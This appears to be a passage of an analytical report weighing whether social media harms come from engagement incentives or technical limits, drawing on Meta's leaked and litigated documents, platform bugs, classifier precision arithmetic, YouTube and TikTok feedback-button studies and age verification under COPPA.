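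The college students wanted money to leave by themselves but would pay to have everyone leave, which supports Haidt's argument about quitting alone. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges also gives his argument some support, because the app reached whole communities at once. However, these results concern students' preferences and a very early version of Facebook. They make it plausible that small effects on individuals add up to a large effect on a generation, but they don't show that this happened.

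Odgers and the National Academies are right that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of the national decline. But that is a demanding standard, and a product can injure many children without changing a national average much. Some of the disagreement is about how much evidence a government should require before it acts, and better experiments won't resolve that.

Governments have begun to act anyway, and their choice of remedy depends on what they think is causing the harm. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 takes away friends, like counts and the recommender system together. New York's much narrower SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from giving anyone under 18 an algorithmically curated feed without a parent's consent, but leaves the rest of the app in place. If teenagers' sleep and body image improved under Australia's law but not under New York's, the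 recommender system would be less likely to be the cause, although the two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

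## What company documents and internal tests show

Platforms run their own experiments and can measure the effect on revenue. They rarely publish the results, but some have become public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and journalists later obtained them. State attorneys general have since uncovered more by suing Meta, Facebook's parent company.

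Most of the public record concerns Meta, and there is little on other platforms. TechSpot mentions emails in which Snapchat staff acknowledged that "Snapstreaks", a feature that encourages daily messaging, led to compulsive behaviour among teenagers. It also mentions internal comments from TikTok, though the company disputes their accuracy. Neither example involves a company testing a safer design.

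A document's value as evidence depends on what it records. Suppose a researcher writes that autoplay keeps teenagers awake. This memo could come from a company that profits from autoplay or from one that has no idea how to help its users sleep, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. Now suppose the files also contain a test in which teenagers slept longer with autoplay off, and an email in which an executive refuses to launch the change because people watched fewer videos. That company had a working fix and rejected it to protect engagement, which almost exactly matches the incentive explanation. Judging a case this way requires the date, the proposed change, its effect on harm, its effect on engagement and the decision, but the public documents seldom include all five.

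### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interactions with friends and family over professionally produced posts and videos. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. According to Metz of CNN Business, the company devised the change that December and launched it early the next year. In 2020 a data scientist wrote that Facebook's teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined".

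Facebook used points to measure how much "meaningful" interaction a post produced. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare earned 30. The company then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a photo with 100 likes and one significant comment would earn 130 points, while a post with 10 likes and an argument in eight significant comments would earn 250.

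The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians soon adapted. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because divisive posts did best. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, but political parties in several countries made similar complaints. In April 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50%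 to 80%.

The control explanation fits the launch at least as well as the incentive explanation does. Facebook wanted friendly conversation and chose comments and reshares as a proxy for it, but the change led to arguments. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. A test on a sample of users wouldn't have revealed how political parties would behave once the whole platform changed. But the company also gained commercially. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much more hostility or misinformation people saw. In 2021 a company spokesperson still defended the idea behind the change, telling CBS News that meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative.

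### Removing the reshare predictions

Facebook's position changed once its staff found something that helped. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Other employees later focused on "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the ranking that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

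In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he didn't think they could "go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

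Of all the public cases about ranking, this comes closest to showing a company reject a tested alternative for commercial reasons. Facebook was already using the technique, staff had evidence that it reduced misinformation, and Zuckerberg made wider use depend on its effect on engagement. But Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much false content the change removed or how much wider use would have reduced engagement. Zuckerberg was clearly willing to give up some reduction in misinformation to protect engagement, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that meant giving up a large reduction to avoid a small loss of engagement, or the reverse.

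An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, explains why some staff wanted to extend the change. The company used a classifier to decide which posts were civic, and the classifier missed many of them in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. The team therefore planned to test three measures that would apply to every post, whatever its subject:

- slowing posts that were moving quickly through chains of reshares
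- demoting posts that were two or more reshares away from the original
- removing the prediction of further shares from the ranking of all content

The test would run for a month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, including a control group of 1%. The team said all three measures had proven effects on misinformation. A colleague pointed out that the data linking long reshare chains to misinformation and inflammatory posts came only from the United States. The reply was that demoting such posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia had already reduced inflammatory content there.

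Incentives and technical limits interacted in this case. Facebook couldn't reliably recognise political posts in many countries. It could get around this by treating all posts alike, but that put more engagement at risk. Either a better classifier or a greater willingness to lose engagement would have helped.

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. This change of judgment, which didn't depend on a new invention, came after user surveys and heavy criticism of Facebook's role in the lead-up to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

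Facebook had an incentive to avoid political retaliation as well as lost engagement. In other leaked documents, which Gizmodo published, employees blamed the shelving of a News Feed update on fears that Republican leaders would accuse the company of liberal bias. According to one internal memo, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking. A different business model wouldn't necessarily remove this incentive, because a platform funded by subscriptions would have to deal with the same politicians.

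### Hiding like counts

The most complete figures come from Project Daisy, a test that hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the likes on their own. Facebook's version of the test ran only in Australia. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper from Harvard researchers who archived Haugen's documents, reports the commercial results. The numbers in brackets are margins of error.

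| Measure | Change on Instagram | Change on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Advertisements seen in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |
| Clicks per advertisement seen | −0.61% (±0.32) | −0.20% (±0.27) |

Instagram users saw about as many advertisements as before but clicked on fewer, and the company probably lost between 0.1% and 1.9% of Instagram's revenue. Engagement fell among teenagers and users overall. The Facebook test was too small to show much about revenue, since its result is consistent with either a loss of 2.5% or a gain of 2.1%.

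The benefits are less clear. Likes became less important to Instagram users, and people who tried the design described positive effects on themselves and others. But according to a Wall Street Journal report that Screenagers quotes, a slide shown to Zuckerberg in 2020 read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Hiding the counts also made it harder to find popular posts. One participant said they might read a meme only if it had about a hundred thousand likes.

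Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram from 3 March 2020. They described the decision as a judgment call and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where older users worried little about likes and only about 5% of users were teenagers. Teenagers on Facebook had, however, responded much as they did on Instagram.

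Instagram didn't launch the feature in March as planned. A later document set out the options of launching it with adjustments and further research or blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. The company explained that some people had found hiding the counts helpful and others had found it annoying.

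The *Case Study* concludes that Meta put commercial interests first. The option of blocking the launch over missed revenue targets supports this, but managers with no interest in revenue might also have hesitated over a change that had no detectable effect on overall well-being and made the app less useful to some people. The choice of default is stronger evidence. Instagram could have hidden the counts for teenagers unless they chose to see them, which would also have accommodated different preferences. Instead, it made hiding them optional, which was likely to change the fewest accounts and therefore lose the least revenue. The Australian survey on hidden likes suggested that an optional setting may also miss the users it would help most.

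### Cosmetic-surgery filters

Filters are camera effects that alter a user's face, for example to mimic the effects of plastic surgery. They aren't part of the recommender system, but the decision about them is relevant because it concerned body image and because Zuckerberg reportedly overruled his executives.

In 2019 Meta executives proposed banning effects that mimic plastic surgery, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*. According to the *Case Study*, the supporters of disabling such filters were Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram; Fidji Simo, then the head of Facebook; and the executives responsible for Instagram's policy and Meta's product design. Fortune (2026) reported from a trial in California that Meta consulted 18 experts, who advised that beauty filters could harm teenage girls, and that it briefly disabled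 the filters.

The states suing Meta allege that Zuckerberg received memos in 2020 describing experts' concerns about eating disorders and body dysmorphia, a condition in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. In early April he cancelled a meeting on the subject and vetoed a ban on cosmetic beauty filters, according to the complaint quoted by Fortune (2023). He allegedly did so because there was a "clear demand" for the filters and he had seen "no data" suggesting they were harmful (Maryland Matters, *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users*). In August 2026 a Tennessee jury saw emails from several executives who opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg (Hughes, 2026, *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*).

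A Meta spokesperson told The Hill that filters exist on every major platform and smartphone camera, and that Meta bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. This rule is narrower than the proposed ban, because a filter can reshape someone's nose without promoting surgery.

A lack of control does not easily explain this decision. Meta had already turned the filters off, so it knew how, and doing so required no prediction about individual users. But it lacked a measurement of harm. The experts gave their professional judgment and Zuckerberg pointed to demand, but the public accounts of the decision describe no experiment testing either claim. His request for data was reasonable, and Meta could have collected the data by giving the filters to a random group of adults and later asking them how they felt about their faces. By restoring the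 filters without such a test, Meta left users to bear the risk that the experts were right.

### What Instagram learned about body image

Haugen's documents included 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, with 70 recommendations in total. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, summarises the six Instagram studies that the Wall Street Journal published. One was about how American girls compare their appearance with other people's on social media. According to the best-known slide, from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

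Facebook responded by publishing some of the slides with annotations explaining that the results reflected only what participants believed and that the research wasn't designed to show whether Instagram caused anything. The one-in-three figure also referred only to girls who already had problems with body image. If 40% of girls had such problems, for instance, a third of them would be about 13% of all girls. That would still be many girls, and Facebook's staff thought the finding important enough to put in a headline. But the slide doesn't identify a change that would have fixed the problem.

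In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test how deactivating Facebook and Instagram affected people. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court documents described in Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Meta has said it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

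The flaw may have been real, since people who know they have quit an app may expect to feel better and so say that they do. But the result agrees with the larger deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which quitting Facebook slightly improved people's mood. Meta helped run that experiment in the same year and allowed the academics to publish it, so it didn't suppress all research of this kind. Still, ending an internal study matters for the control explanation, because a company that stops measuring a harm can later say truthfully that it doesn't know how to prevent it.

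Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) describes a more recent internal study. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then reviewed by hand a sample of the posts they had seen over three months. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. These posts prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, passed judgment on body types or concerned disordered eating. A broader category, which also included risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the 223 teenagers saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

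Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether the posts or the bad feelings came first, because teenagers who already felt bad might have looked for such posts. Griffiths and colleagues' study of TikTok users with eating disorders has the same limitation.

The study also tested Meta's existing screening tools, which missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, according to tech360.tv. If the tools had removed everything they could detect, the sensitive share of the unhappy teenagers' feeds would have fallen by less than half a percentage point, assuming the tools worked equally well for every group. Instagram's rules didn't ban this material, so tools built to enforce those rules would have been unlikely to catch it.

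This suggests a limit on the company's control. Staff could recognise the posts by hand, but the company had no automatic way to find them among everything on Instagram. The recommender could still deliver them, because a model that predicts what a particular girl will linger on can learn to show her pictures of thin bodies without anyone labelling them.

Even so, the company may have had the means to build a better tool. Piccardi and colleagues screened political posts with far fewer resources, although judging images of bodies is probably harder. According to 段 on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, the teenagers were seeing a lot of content that Meta's own advisers had recommended limiting. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta was working to align what teenagers see with a PG-13 film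 rating. Reuters doesn't describe any fix that Meta tested and rejected, so the study is stronger evidence of a problem than of Meta's motive.

### Internal evidence on compulsive use

Several of Meta's internal documents about compulsive use became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. The state's First Judicial District Court quotes or describes them in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which rules against the company.

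The earliest document is a 2018 report. Witnesses testified that it described autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates as "addictive-like". Meta therefore had a list of suspect features eight years before the trial. The judgment doesn't record whether anyone at the company tested removing them, how removing them would have affected teenagers' sleep, or how much it would have reduced engagement.

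A presentation from May 2020 comes closer to describing a trade-off. It included a graphic with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". Staff evidently understood that notifications bring people back to the app, but the graphic showed only what they expected, and the judgment quotes no test result to support it. If teenagers on Instagram responded as users did in Facebook's year-long test of notifications, sending fewer might eventually have been good for business, and Meta's mistake would have been to look only at the short term.

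In August 2022 another presentation, "Late Night Use", reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. It also found that 7.4% used the app late enough that most people would lose sleep. About 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024. If 18.3% of them showed the same behaviours, that would be almost 36,000 teenagers. These figures are based on behaviour, not diagnoses, and they don't show how many of the teenagers would have struggled without Instagram's ranking.

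The statement most directly about the recommender system comes from a June 2023 presentation: "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". The presentation also stated that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, which roughly means that they ran into more harmful content and behaviour. The statement about ranking could mean that Meta gave engagement more weight for teenagers than for adults, which is the more obvious reading, or that the weights were identical and teenagers engaged more.

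Suppose the ranking gives a weight of 10 to a predicted comment and 1 to a predicted worthwhile rating. If an adult has a 0.02 chance of commenting on a typical post and a 0.40 chance of rating it worthwhile, the comment contributes 0.2 of a total score of 0.6, or a third. If a teenager is just as likely to rate the post worthwhile but has a 0.10 chance of commenting, the comment contributes 1.0 of a total of 1.4, or 71%. Engagement dominates the teenager's feed even though both feeds use the same formula. Meta would still be responsible for keeping that formula once its researchers had noticed the effect.

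Narayanan testified for the state that Meta could also ask users more often what they value, include well-being among the ranking's goals, and measure a feed's long-term value instead of relying on short experiments. These alternatives are plausible, but the judgment quotes no tests of them, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the reshare change, which Facebook had already tried.

The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta quotes a November 2016 document that gives the company's overall goal as "total teen time spent", and another that records Zuckerberg's decision to make teenagers the top priority for 2017. These quotations suggest that Meta was pursuing long sessions.

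The complaint also alleges that Meta found that its "Time Spent" tools, which were meant to help people manage their use, gave inaccurate figures. Meta allegedly kept the tools because withdrawing a well-being feature would look bad. If this is true, Meta could easily have told users that the figures were wrong, even if the tools were difficult to fix.

### Meta's replies

Meta's main objection is that its opponents choose which documents the public sees. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that critics were relying on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". The objection has some force, because a whistleblower or a plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to publicise a memo showing that a manager fixed a problem a week after a researcher raised it. If a company approved 80 of 100 safety proposals, its opponents could still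 fill a complaint with the other 20. The leaked documents therefore can't show how often Meta puts engagement first.

But a selective set of documents can still show an individual decision. Zuckerberg may have accepted many other proposals, but he still set a condition for extending the reshare change. Missing context could matter if, for example, a later test showed that the wider change didn't reduce misinformation. If that evidence exists, Meta has it and would have had a strong reason to release it.

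Meta can also point out that employees' opinions aren't company policy. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" that an employee circulated in May 2018. The employee accepted that people used Facebook less as soon as the ranking was turned off, but argued that ranking had made friendships on the site less meaningful. Because the feed hides posts from people a user isn't interested in, the employee reasoned, there is no downside to adding them as friends, and long lists of such friends help bad content to spread. The presentation was one employee's theory, which colleagues disputed in the comments, so it would be misleading to quote it as an admission by Facebook.

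Decisions and test results are harder to dismiss in this way. Stepanov reported what the chief executive had told her about a launch, and the Daisy figures were measurements. The 2018 "addictive-like" report falls in between, because it shows what some staff believed about the features but not whether they were right.

The company's internal survey results also need careful reading. When lawyers cited a figure on how many young users had seen explicit images, Stone replied that it came from a 2021 survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts, according to Shepparton News. Tennessee's complaint contains a similar dispute about bullying. Meta published an estimate that posts breaking its bullying and harassment rules made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram, while an internal survey from around the same time found that 28.3% of users had witnessed bullying in the previous week.

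Tennessee argues that the published figure was misleading because most bullying doesn't break Meta's rules. That may be true, but the figures also differ because the published one counts views and the other counts people. Someone who looks at 600 posts in a week, each with a 0.055% chance of breaking the rules, has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one rule-breaking post. Both figures could be accurate, but a parent would probably want to know the one that counts people.

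Meta denies that it has put engagement before safety, as Monika Bickert, then its head of global policy management, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2021). The company has adopted many safety changes. Facebook limited the reshare predictions for civic and health content, and Instagram eventually let people hide like counts. In late 2025 Meta said it would remove nudity and explicit sexual activity from what teenagers see, with some exceptions for medical and educational material. The New Mexico court accepted that the company had significantly improved its protections for adolescents, but noted that it did so during the litigation.

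A list of adopted safety changes doesn't show how well they worked or how they affected engagement. A company could produce a long list while rejecting every safety measure that reduces engagement. The informative cases are changes that reduced both harm and engagement. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing all its tests of safety changes from a given year, including changes it decided not to launch.

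## Failures that companies were trying to prevent

Meta's documents show managers turning down changes that might have reduced harm. The company also built safeguards that failed even though it wanted them to work.

Facebook demotes posts that its outside fact-checkers have disputed. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed and found that the ranking was promoting these posts instead, increasing their views by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks but recurred until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. They called it a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks", a figure that doesn't measure how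 many posts were harmful. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) traces the bug to 2019, about two years before anyone noticed its effects.

Futurism reports that Meta blamed a software bug and told The Verge that the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". Weak incentives don't explain why the fault happened, because Facebook had built the demotion system itself and it's hard to see why it would have wanted the system to promote posts it was meant to demote. They could explain why the fault lasted five months, since a company that cared more might have assigned more engineers to it and fixed it before March.

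The error on Instagram was much shorter. On 26 February 2025 users began to report videos of gore in Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos. Some of these users had set the app's Sensitive Content Control to its strictest level. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that the videos came from accounts with names such as "PeopleDyingHub" and that some of the videos had millions of views. The next day Meta apologised and said it had fixed the error. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that the company gave no details of what had gone wrong. Meta also wouldn't reveal how many people had seen the videos.

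One reason for the difference in speed may be that Instagram's users could see the error, while Facebook's users in 2021 could not tell that a false post should have appeared lower in their feeds.

Gore remained on Instagram after Meta fixed the error. Between February and April 2025, CBS News found more than 600 accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos. Gambling sites, pornography agencies and other advertisers that Meta had banned were paying some of these accounts to post promotions among the gore. Those payments bypassed Meta's advertising business, so the company had both financial and reputational reasons to stop them.

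Faults can also make a platform too strict. In late 2025 another bug more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake, though only for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### How much hate speech classifiers catch

Bugs can be fixed, but some safeguards perform badly even when the software works as designed. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 included estimates that Facebook took action on only 3–5% of hate speech and 0.6% of posts containing violence and incitement (The Next Web, 2021). A senior engineer doubted that the company would ever build a model that could catch most harmful posts, especially on sensitive subjects.

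Facebook's vice president of integrity replied the same weekend in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He argued that the right measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech, rather than removals. He reported that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. Facebook had also said for years that its technology found most of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, and by 2021 the reported share was over 97%.

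These numbers can all be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40 of them, 39 of which it found by itself. It has removed 4% of the hate speech, and it found 97.5% of what it removed. If it also demotes many of the other 960 posts, few people may see them. Someone who heard only the 97% figure would probably think Facebook catches nearly all hate speech, although Rosen acknowledged that the figure doesn't show what the company misses.

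Rosen explained the low removal rate by saying that Facebook automatically removes a post only if it is very confident that it is hate speech. A lower threshold would also delete posts by people who are condemning hate speech or describing their experience of it. The arithmetic supports his explanation.

A hate speech classifier with 95% recall would catch 95 of every 100 hateful posts, and with 99% specificity it would leave alone 99 of every 100 harmless ones. Few real classifiers are likely to be this good. The table shows what would happen if such a classifier screened a million posts.

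| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

In the top row, hateful posts make up the same share of all posts as Rosen's figure gives for views. The classifier finds 95% of them, but about 21 of every 22 posts it flags are harmless, because it also flags 1% of the harmless posts, which vastly outnumber the hateful ones. If Facebook deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would remove thousands of people's harmless posts along with 475 hateful ones.

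Meta now publishes its precision, the share of its removals that are correct, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram across all types of content. To reach 91% in the top row without missing more hate speech, the classifier could flag no more than about 47 harmless posts in a million, instead of 9,995. A platform can instead raise precision by acting only on the most obvious cases, but this lets most of the hate speech through. A removal rate of 3–5% may therefore reflect a cautious threshold as much as a poor model.

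When a flag is uncertain, a company can demote the post or send it to human reviewers instead of deleting it. Rosen said Facebook did both. Demoting a post by mistake does less harm than deleting it, because some readers still see it.

### What the figures since 2025 can show

Meta changed its threshold for removing content in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. Worse results since then therefore don't necessarily mean that its technology got worse. The share of Facebook views that go to violent and graphic content has roughly tripled, and Meta has given a different reason for almost every change in that share.

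| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

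The figures for early 2025 come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the rest come from Meta's reports. They reflect a deliberate choice, an improvement in control, a change in the news and a change in how reviewers label the sample of posts Meta uses to estimate prevalence. If retraining reviewers can noticeably change the estimate, Meta is still working out what counts as a violation, which is a specification problem.

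The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors platforms, found that violent threats rose steeply in the six months after Meta eased its rules. Political events may explain some of the rise, since the study compares two different periods. But to the extent that the policy change caused it, the extra threats were a foreseeable result of Meta's decision. They are not evidence that Meta's classifiers had lost the ability to find threats.

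The clearest evidence that technology limited what Meta could prevent comes from adult nudity on Facebook. Its share of views fell by nearly a third, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and its ownership, advertising business and rule against nudity stayed the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes an earlier test in which such models were also better than both the existing automation and human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities.

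### Languages with fewer resources

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they tend to be worst in languages for which a company has collected few. One result was that Facebook had trouble recognising political posts in countries at risk of violence. In Haugen's documents, staff also complained that the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, two of the most widely spoken languages in the world.

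This limit was only partly technical. In October 2021 The New York Times reported from the same documents that 87% of Facebook's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it left out the outside fact-checkers, many of whom work in other countries. Even so, there were plenty of Bengali speakers Facebook could have paid to label examples in their language.

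Global averages can hide the problem. If Meta made 90% of its removals in languages where 95% of removals were correct, and the other 10% in languages where only 55% were correct, its overall precision would still be 91%. A breakdown by language would show whether the gap has closed.

### Buttons for unwanted videos

Platforms also ask users to correct the feed themselves, with buttons such as "Not interested". *Does this button work?*, a September 2022 report by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky for the nonprofit Mozilla, tested these buttons on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's controls, chosen at random for that person. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

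"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube objected that the controls apply to a particular video or channel and aren't meant to block a whole topic. That describes the software reasonably well, but a person who rejects a video about someone eating silica gel presumably doesn't want one about gummy antacids either.

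Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got nearly the opposite result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then tried one method of getting rid of it. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly worked best, removing 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video.

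The gap between 11% and 88% probably comes more from how the accounts behaved than from the button itself. Automated accounts press it every time, while Mozilla's volunteers carried on using YouTube as usual and may have watched more of what they had rejected. The two teams also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for similar videos and Liu and colleagues looked for channels on a list. The button evidently has some effect, but getting it takes more persistence than most people have. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of 300 American YouTube users didn't know the button existed.

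The most recent test, on TikTok, had a similar result. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built automated accounts with an interest in cooking, then copied their viewing histories to compare how different behaviour changed the feed. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last share was not statistically different from that of an account with no history.

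The researchers repeated the test five times each with cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and began watching the topic again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs in which the account had only skipped videos and in 5 of the 15 in which it had used the button. Two of those five runs concerned fitness, which some people with eating disorders have good reason to avoid. But TikTok can't easily tell whether someone who watches fitness videos again has changed their mind or had a moment of weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their model of impulsive and reflective users.

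The failure of user controls is weaker evidence of a technical limit than the ranking faults are, because it isn't obvious that the companies badly wanted the controls to work. TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or shows it after a long press on the video, and could move it somewhere more visible without doing any research.

### Telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old

Meta bars children under 13 from Facebook and Instagram and gives teenagers more protection than adults. Both rules depend on knowing users' ages, and children lie about theirs. Meta's motives are mixed, because a 12-year-old adds to its audience but also exposes the company to lawsuits. In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court considered the problem of determining users' ages in detail and largely accepted that it is hard.

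The court distinguished between the age limits of 13 and 18. People near 18 usually leave plenty of evidence of their age, such as a history of purchases, and if Meta guesses wrong they can show a driver's licence or passport. People near 13 usually have no identification, no credit and few transactions in their own names. Meta therefore has less evidence of their age, and they have no easy way to correct a wrong guess.

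Suppose a model's age estimates are right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If Meta challenged everyone with an estimated age below 13, it would miss 37% of children aged twelve and a half and wrongly challenge 37% of those aged thirteen and a half. If it challenged only people with an estimated age below 11, it would wrongly challenge about 5% of the older group but miss 84% of the younger one. No threshold makes both error rates low, because the two groups are only a year apart and the model's errors are typically larger than that. Only a more accurate model would lower both rates, and building one requires data about children.

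The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) prohibits companies from knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13 unless they meet certain requirements, such as notifying the parents and getting their consent. The rules count passive tracking as collection. The court found that COPPA hinders Meta's efforts to train a classifier, because the law protects the data that would make the classifier more accurate. The court's own order has a similar effect. When Meta confirms that a user is under 13, it must delete the account and all the user's personal information, which a model could have learned from.

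In early 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, said that in certain cases it wouldn't act against services that collect personal information only to determine a user's age. That may give companies some room to try determining users' ages. But the court didn't think it could rely on the policy, because the agency could reverse it and the underlying rule hasn't changed.

The state had proposed stricter checks, including making the youngest users obtain identification or have a judge determine their age. The court rejected these as unworkable and predicted that children would move to platforms that weren't part of the case. Phone companies and app stores may know more about a child's age, but the court had no jurisdiction over them. The court adopted Meta's own proposals, though it called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must use its reasonable best efforts to develop,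 within two years, a model for detecting users under 13. When its systems predict that a user in New Mexico is under 13, Meta must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't provide it within 30 days.

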